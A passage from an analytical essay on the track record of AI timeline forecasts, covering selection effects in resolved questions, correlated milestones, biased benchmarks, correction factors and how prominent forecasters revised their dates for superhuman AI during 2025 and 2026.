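Cautious forecasters do much better in slow-moving fields than in fast-moving ones. This fits the results of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, where assuming no change was hard to beat overall but would have failed badly on AI benchmarks.

Caution of this kind cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the superforecasters in that tournament were willing to predict rapid change in carbon capture. They expected machines to remove 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's figures.

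Limited technical knowledge is another plausible cause. In the tournament, experts forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters. They did not do so for time horizons in 2026, though by then the panel's superforecasters had spent a year on questions about AI. But the two groups also differed in temperament and social circle, and the published results do not separate the effects of those differences from the effect of knowledge.

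The evidence that forecasters went wrong by rushing is mixed. Todd describes his own forecasts for the panel as rushed. But superforecasters spent about twice as long on the panel's first surveys as experts did, so a lack of time cannot explain why they expected less progress.

The AI Digest survey has more direct evidence, because some entrants wrote down their reasons. Epoch AI found that entrants who forecast scores below 0.9 on the machine-learning benchmark RE-Bench gave little explanation, and one called the answer "a naive guess". Those who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2, a range that included the actual score of 1.13, relied more on past rates of improvement. Some others forecast more than 1.82, probably because they had not checked the information supplied with the survey, which gave 1.82 as the highest possible score. Some entrants therefore guessed carelessly, but it is unclear how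 many, because only a minority explained their answers.

### Why people expected too much of cars and coding tools

A successful demonstration shows that a machine can do a task, but not how often it fails. If a car needs rescuing once every 100 miles on average, the chance that it completes a 20-mile demonstration without help is e^(−20/100), or about 82%. Passengers usually couldn't tell it from a car that needs rescuing once every 10,000 miles.

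Serious failures are much rarer and take far longer to measure. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If driverless cars were equally dangerous, their chance of driving 300 million miles without a fatal crash would be about 5% (e^(−3)). A company would therefore need about that many miles without one to be 95% confident that its cars were safer by this measure. At Waymo's recent pace in California, that would take more than two years. Companies can learn sooner from minor crashes, which are more common, but they still need far more driving than a demonstration provides.

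A system that answers 94% of a benchmark's questions correctly has done very well, but a taxi service that completed only 94% of its trips safely would have to close.

Rare failures also have legal and commercial consequences. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended the company's driverless permits within weeks, and General Motors shut down the service the following year. Aurora was already running trucks with nobody in the driver's seat when it put people back there at the manufacturer's request. Better driving software alone would not have prevented that delay. But the carmakers did not publish the reasoning behind their dates, so nobody can show exactly which of these problems they overlooked.

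Carmakers also had reasons to promise early dates, since a confident plan helps to attract investors and engineers. If such incentives matter, people with nothing to sell should have given later dates, and the researchers surveyed in 2016 did. Their median date for automating truck driving was 2027, while the carmakers were promising driverless services for 2019 to 2021. The comparison is imperfect because the jobs differ, but it supports the idea that incentives made the companies' forecasts worse.

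Economists and machine-learning experts expected too much of AI in METR's 2025 trial with programmers, probably because they generalised from earlier experiments in which the work was easier for AI. They could earn money for accurate forecasts, so a lack of incentive does not explain their error.

It is also easy to notice the time AI saves and forget the time spent using it. Suppose that requesting and checking a suggestion takes five minutes and that a suggestion worth accepting saves ten. Developers who accept 44% of suggestions, about the highest rate consistent with the trial's results, save an average of 4.4 minutes per suggestion but spend five, so they end up slower even though some suggestions are very good. If better tools raised the acceptance rate to 60%, the same developers would save six minutes for every five spent. These times are invented, but they show how a moderate improvement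 in reliability could turn a loss into a gain, as may have happened in METR's later trial.

### Testing the explanations

Correcting for one year's errors can make the next year's forecasts worse. Cotra came third in AI Digest's survey for 2025, but when she reviewed her forecasts she found them somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue (partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date). Lowering benchmark forecasts for 2026 in response would have been a mistake. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 came out and she decided her new forecasts were too low.

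Claims about curves and trends are the easiest to check, because anyone can apply a rule to old scores and compare its predictions with newer ones. Todd reports correcting both errors about trends and curves by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately afterwards. This is encouraging, but the evidence covers few forecasts and less than a year. A better test would apply the same rules to many benchmarks, including those on which progress stalled.

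Explanations about motives are much harder to test. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had largely determined Cotra's conclusion in advance. The commenter argued that if she had used a higher figure for progress in methods, she would have changed something else to keep the date respectable. Scott Alexander replied that she had little choice, because only one suitable study existed. Cotra had cited a second study, a 2013 report by Katja Grace, but it also found much slower progress than AI later made.

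The commenter answered that Cotra had shortened her timeline in 2022 by making about five other changes, so the model did leave room for judgement. She had said that those changes came mostly from further thought and discussion rather than from events. This fits both the theory of social pressure and an honest researcher noticing mistakes, and the commenter conceded that the theory is hard to disprove. The error in the growth rate is large enough to account for most of the delay without social pressure.

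## What past accuracy can say about future timelines

Advanced AI may arrive sooner than forecasters now expect, but their record supports this less strongly than it appears to. Many forecasters underestimated how soon AI would pass tests and prove theorems, though some ways of counting exaggerate this error. Most of the record also concerns dates a few years ahead, while the disputed timelines run for decades.

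### Counting only what has resolved

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 milestones a median of 10 years, and that each milestone is equally likely to arrive in any year if it has not arrived already. The chance that a milestone arrives within t years is

1 − 2^(−t/10)

After five years, about 29 of the 100 milestones have arrived, after an average wait of 2.4 years. The forecaster has made no mistake, but someone who looks only at those 29 will conclude that the forecaster expected waits four times too long. The longer waits that would correct this impression are among the other 71 milestones, none of which has resolved yet. About 12 of those will take more than 30 years.

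Something similar happened on Metaculus. By mid-2021, seven of its 41 questions about the dates of AI events had resolved, six of them before the community's median date. Five of those six resolved before the date by which the community had given them only a 25% chance of resolving. But the community had given four of the 41 questions a chance of between 25% and 50% of resolving by mid-2021, and one did, which is about what those probabilities imply.

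The remedy is to count every question, resolved or not. This means adding up the probabilities the forecaster gave to each event happening by the scoring date and comparing the total with the number of events that happened. In the invented example, both numbers are 29. When Levermore did this for the 2016 survey, the researchers' probabilities added up to about 9 milestones, and 10 had happened.

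This bias does not explain the low forecasts for MATH and MMLU, because those questions had fixed dates and would have resolved on time even if AI had made no progress.

### The number of independent tests

A fair count can still be weak evidence, because AI milestones tend to arrive early or late together. If every pair of n questions has the same correlation r, the questions are worth only this many independent ones:

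n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

For the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey, the result depends heavily on r:

| Correlation between milestones | Equivalent number of independent milestones |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 7.8 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 |

Nobody has measured the correlation, and it surely varies between pairs of milestones. Translation and essay writing depend on the same language models, while poker and laundry have little in common. If the correlation were a moderate 0.3, 32 milestones would provide about as much evidence as three independent ones. Adding more of the same kind would hardly help, since a thousand would be equivalent to only 3.3.

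Correlation between milestones also widens the range of results that sound forecasts can produce. If each of 32 milestones has a 29% chance of being met, the expected number met is about 9. A count of 17 would be very surprising if the milestones were independent, because the standard deviation would be 2.6, but unremarkable if their pairwise correlation were 0.3, which raises the standard deviation to 8.2. So Levermore's count of 10 is only weak evidence that the researchers' forecasts were sound.

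A varied record of forecasts is more informative than a long one. If the 32 milestones fell into four unrelated groups of eight, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each group, they would provide as much information as about seven independent milestones instead of two. Forecasts about driving or hydrogen prices therefore add more to the record than another set of forecasts about language models.

The same arithmetic applies to forecasters who agree. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks timelines from 15 people and organisations, many of whom read one another's work. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the 15 timelines give about as much information as two independent forecasts. Sarma and colleagues argue that the move towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power all show it. The methods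 differ, but the people using them were reacting to the same few AI systems, so their agreement adds less than if they had worked from separate evidence.

### Why benchmarks are a biased sample

A benchmark is useful to developers only if it separates today's models from slightly better ones. A test on which every model scores zero, and will probably keep scoring zero, attracts little interest. Researchers therefore tend to build benchmarks for tasks on which AI is about to improve. They also tend to choose tasks that a program can mark, and much human work meets neither condition.

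Once a benchmark becomes popular, companies train their models to do well on it. Anthropic often lists SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, and Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to raise scores on this test. Rapid progress on such a benchmark partly reflects the effort spent on it, so forecasting its scores partly means predicting what companies will work on.

A high benchmark score may also be weak evidence that AI can do the work the benchmark represents. RE-Bench tests machine-learning research, but its tasks are self-contained and give quick feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and several projects at once. Epoch AI therefore does not take a high score on RE-Bench as proof that AI can automate research.

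This argument has limits, since models soon did well on some benchmarks that researchers had designed to resist the methods of the time, such as FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's o3 scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a version of the ARC puzzles, but by the middle of 2026 the median Metaculus forecast for the best score before 2027 was 96.5%. However, both tests use problems whose answers a program can check, which is the kind of task on which AI has improved fastest.

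### From short-range skill to long-range views

The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants in the 2022 tournament into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions, then compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the people who forecast the next few years well had shared a view of the distant future, that view would have deserved extra weight.

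The tournament therefore gives no reason to trust either the worried or the calm participants more. It cannot show that short-range skill is useless at long range, because nobody yet knows whose estimates for 2100 are right. The 38 questions also measure skill only roughly, and random measurement error pulls correlations towards zero.

The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030 and will test forecasts made eight years ahead. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote one of the early surveys, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one; if not, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one (0.99 ÷ 0.91), because both groups expected that outcome.

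In the AI Digest survey for 2025, people who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the other entrants. The others' forecasts were very slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Since 90% of entrants expected HLMI by 2040, the comparison provides almost no evidence about people who expect it in 2060 or later.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel shows that short-range and long-range forecasts can be only weakly connected. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists about an AI system that could outdo a strong professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert's middle estimate for the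 year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel will not agree this century. When that is included, the overall chance of agreement reaches 50% in the year when the chance conditional on agreement this century reaches 62.5% (50 ÷ 80). A straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures puts this at about 2057. The superforecasters' median, also conditional on agreement this century, was 2047.

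During the same survey, a new model nearly reached the level these panellists had forecast for coding tasks at the end of the year. But their long-range views had changed only a little since the panel began. On a ten-point scale of technologies' importance, where electricity is at 8 and agriculture at 9, the experts' average expectation for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The panellists may have been stubborn, or they may have been right to change their views so little if faster progress on coding tests is weak evidence of AI's importance in 2040.

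### How people can agree on trends and differ by decades

Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagree about how much benchmarks reveal. According to Epoch AI, this is a crucial reason why their timelines differ. One can divide the wait for HLMI into two parts:

wait for HLMI = wait for top benchmark scores + wait for everything the benchmarks leave out

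Suppose two people both expect AI to reach top benchmark scores in two years, but one expects HLMI three years after that and the other expects it 15 years after. If the top scores arrive a year early, both can move their HLMI dates a year earlier and still be 12 years apart. No benchmark result can settle their dispute, because they disagree only about how long HLMI will take once AI has reached the top scores.

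By November 2026, the dispute was also about whether better AI could keep improving AI research with a fixed supply of computing power. If it could, years of progress might happen in months. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil put the chance of this within three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040.

A simple calculation shows why early evidence may not separate these views. Suppose AI research becomes twice as productive in the first year, and each later doubling takes k times as long as the one before. The time needed for ten doublings is

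1 + k + k² + … + k⁹ years

| k | Two doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, each doubling is faster | 1.7 years | 3.2 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 10 years |
| 1.2, each doubling is slower | 2.2 years | 26 years |

These numbers are invented. The date of the second doubling differs by only half a year between the first and last cases, which would be hard to detect with current measurements, but the date of the tenth differs by almost 23 years.

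Erdil expects AI to improve soon, even though his timeline for full automation is long. He thinks that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Someone who saw only these short-range forecasts might guess that he expected full automation within a few years.

### Correcting a timeline for past errors

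If forecasters have consistently predicted milestones too late, the obvious correction is to shorten the remaining time in all their forecasts by the same factor. The next table applies this correction to an invented timeline for HLMI, counting from the start of 2027. The uncorrected timeline gives a 10% chance of HLMI within 3 years, a 50% chance within 15 and a 90% chance within 45.

| Correction | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
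|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2030 | 2042 | 2072 |
| Waits 1.5 times shorter | 2029 | 2037 | 2057 |
| Waits 3 times shorter | 2028 | 2032 | 2042 |
| Waits 1.5 times longer | mid-2031 | mid-2049 | mid-2094 |

The correction moves late dates much more than early ones, and the choice of factor matters enormously. The record does not supply one factor, because the errors differ between fields. These are the results for three tasks from the 2016 survey:

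| Task | Expected wait | Actual wait | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam contestants | 34 years | about 9½ years | 3.6 times too long |
| Outrun the fastest people | nearly 12 years | just under 10 years | 1.2 times too long |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | under 6 years | over 10 years, on a strict reading | at least 1.8 times too short |

A single result is also a poor estimate of a forecaster's bias. Even for the perfectly calibrated forecaster described earlier, about one milestone in six would arrive at least 3.6 times sooner than its median forecast. The mathematics forecasts look biased because many of them were wrong in the same direction, not because any one missed by a large factor.

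Correcting for a past error can also make forecasts worse. AlphaGo won earlier than expected, but in Levermore's scoring of the survey, shortening the predicted wait for all 32 milestones made the forecasts less accurate.

The results of Metaculus's tournament on AI progress are also evidence against correcting all forecasts by the same factor. Open Philanthropy found that the bias on benchmark questions differed significantly from the bias on questions about research publications and computing power. The tournament forecasts were less informative than usual for the site. On a scale where chance scores zero and higher is better, they averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus's resolved questions about quantities.

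Choosing a correction factor for HLMI is especially difficult because the definition covers every task. If AI could do mathematics by 2030, office work by 2035 and skilled manual work by 2045, HLMI would arrive in 2045. It would still arrive in 2045 if AI could do mathematics by 2027, because HLMI requires all three. The most relevant correction factor would therefore come from slower fields such as robot hands, where forecasters have often been too optimistic.

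However, this calculation assumes that progress in one field does not speed up progress in the others. Kokotajlo expects AI that automates AI research to quickly overcome many of AI's current weaknesses, including its need for large amounts of data. If he is right, errors in forecasting programming and mathematics affect every other forecast date. The choice of correction factor therefore depends on this feedback, about which Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree.

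People who adjust forecasts for past errors also risk counting those errors twice. In 2021 Lifland's median for AGI was 2060. After he and others underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, he moved it to 2050, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Adjusting the 2050 date by a factor based on the MATH error would count that error again. By late 2026, most people who published timelines knew about the earlier errors and had probably allowed for them to some extent.

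### An attempt to rescale "AI 2027"

Lifland and Kokotajlo tried this kind of correction on their own scenario. The scenario's step from fully automated programming to superintelligence takes up 2027, which began 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after. At the 65% pace that they measured in February 2026, those waits become

21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or late 2027

33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or mid-2029

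They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The same measured pace therefore led to dates up to a year apart, depending on whether they expected it to continue.

On the simple calculation, their later estimate of 75% would put the period between August 2027 and the end of 2028. The estimate is based on a few benchmarks, revenue figures and computing trends, and changing it by ten percentage points moves the end of the period about seven months earlier. This method also keeps any mistake in the scenario about the order of events, because it changes only how fast they happen.

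### How timelines moved in 2025 and 2026

The AI 2027 forecasters have published their changes of mind in unusual detail. The dates below are their median forecasts for AGI, which they now define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Some older forecasts used slightly different definitions.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
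| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 by December | 2050 in July |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates two to four years later in the nine months after AI 2027 appeared. Kokotajlo thought events were going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. Lifland's reasons included corrections to their forecasting model and METR's finding that AI had slowed programmers down. Some of these revisions came from finding faults in a model rather than from anything AI companies had done.

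Several newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing 2027, the year the authors had thought most likely in April 2025, with their later medians. The most likely year is normally earlier than the median for an event that might happen soon but could also take decades. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 in April 2025, so he was never confident in the 2027 date.

Other people's timelines moved in the same direction. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, recalls that after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, many people came to expect AGI soon, but that later in 2025 they moved their forecasts to even later dates than they had given before the release.

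In early 2026 the dates began moving earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives new measurements as one reason. The project had assumed in January that the time horizon of the best AI doubled every 5.5 months, and in April it assumed 4 to 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered, from three years to one, his estimate of the time horizon an AI would need before a company would rather lose all its human programmers than the AI. He based this change on judgement rather than measurement, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. It removes 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), or about six months at the new rate.

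*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the forecasters' timelines had become only slightly shorter by August 2026. The forecasters had added new methods and better evidence, and felt "somewhat more confident".

Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. "Superhuman" here means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, a 50% chance before 2029. In the update, they also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

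Their most important evidence was METR's assessment of the pace of work inside Anthropic. They calculated from it that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

They then produced new dates for the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
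| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on Epoch AI's capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their August model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The dates fall within about a year and a half of one another, but the methods are not independent. Several rely on METR's report or Anthropic's figures, so an error in either could move several dates at once.

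Three days later, Patel (2026) reported a similar change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Progress in mathematics was a major reason. Patel accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that AI has shown little ability to ask powerful new questions or open new fields of mathematics. But he thinks this matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand concepts, while AI companies mainly want methods that improve their models, even if nobody knows why they work. A machine that keeps combining known ideas could be very valuable to those companies.

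Patel also cites evidence from inside the companies. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, use of coding agents by the researchers who used AI most rose from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. These figures show that use rose quickly, but they are weaker evidence of faster progress, because spending measures what the companies put in and the companies measured the work themselves.

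Another weakness in the argument from mathematics to AI research is that research ideas are harder to check than proofs. Testing an idea for training a better model may require an expensive experiment, and an improvement found in a small model may disappear in a large one.

### What a changed forecast is evidence of

Metaculus forecasts show how misleading a change in a median date can be. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) asked the site's forecasters for a date. The last column shows the chance they gave to such a system by April 2030, calculated by drawing straight lines between the published points.

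| Forecast made | 25% date | Median | 75% date | Chance by April 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 | 50% |
| Late October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 | about 33% |
| Mid-2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 | about 44% |

The first row comes from an earlier version of the question on Metaculus. When people are very unsure about a date, a modest change in their probabilities can move the median by years. Here the median moved to a date more than three years later and then almost all the way back, while the forecast chance of general AI by April 2030 fell by only 17 percentage points and then rose by 11.

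A forecaster's median date can move later even if the forecaster learns nothing unexpected. If an event has the same chance of happening every year and a median wait of ten years, the median wait is still ten years after five years without it, so the median date has moved five years later.

A larger change does show that something surprised the forecaster. A consistent forecaster's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after seeing the next piece of evidence. Suppose they see a 10% chance of a report that would raise their estimate to 75%, and a 90% chance of one that would lower it to 25%:

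0.1 × 75% + 0.9 × 25% = 30%

Their estimate today should be 30%. If they had thought the dramatic report likely, they would already have been closer to 75%. A jump to 75% therefore shows that they thought the report unlikely, but not that 75% is correct. They decide how far to move using the same judgement that did not anticipate the report.

The AI Futures Project faced an acute form of this problem in November. Its model had given an observation less than a 4% chance, so either something rare had happened, the model was wrong, or the observation was wrong. The project explored several explanations for the model's error but reached no strong conclusions. Its February 2027 date comes from the few model runs that matched the observation, and those runs share the structure of the model that had just failed badly.

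The measurement also matters. Suppose, for illustration, that METR would report such a speed-up 90% of the time if it were real. The second possibility is that METR would mistakenly report one if the true speed-up were smaller. Starting from the model's 4%, the chance that the speed-up is real becomes:

| Chance of a mistaken report | Chance that the speed-up is real |
|---|---|
| 20% | 16% |
| 5% | 43% |
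| 1% | 79% |

METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's overall pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate, so a much smaller speed-up is possible. The forecasters also had other evidence, and they may reasonably have decided that 4% had been far too low. If so, their confidence in August was misplaced, and they have had little time to test their new estimate.

An older revision shows that forecasters can have good evidence for changing a date and still choose the wrong new one. The Decoder reported that the median forecast for a companion question about "weakly general" AI (Anthony, 2020) moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. The question requires a single system to meet all the criteria, which include solving the mathematics section of a college entrance exam and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. January 2026 passed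 without a resolution, and by the middle of the year the median was September 2027. The forecasters were probably right to move the date earlier, since few people would now defend 2042, but they moved it somewhat too far.

Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gives about 20%. The outcome will favour Kokotajlo's view by at least 2.5 to one if this happens, and Erdil's by at least 1.6 to one (0.8 ÷ 0.5) if it doesn't. In the second case, someone who now thinks the two views equally plausible would give Erdil's a little over a 60% chance of being the better one.
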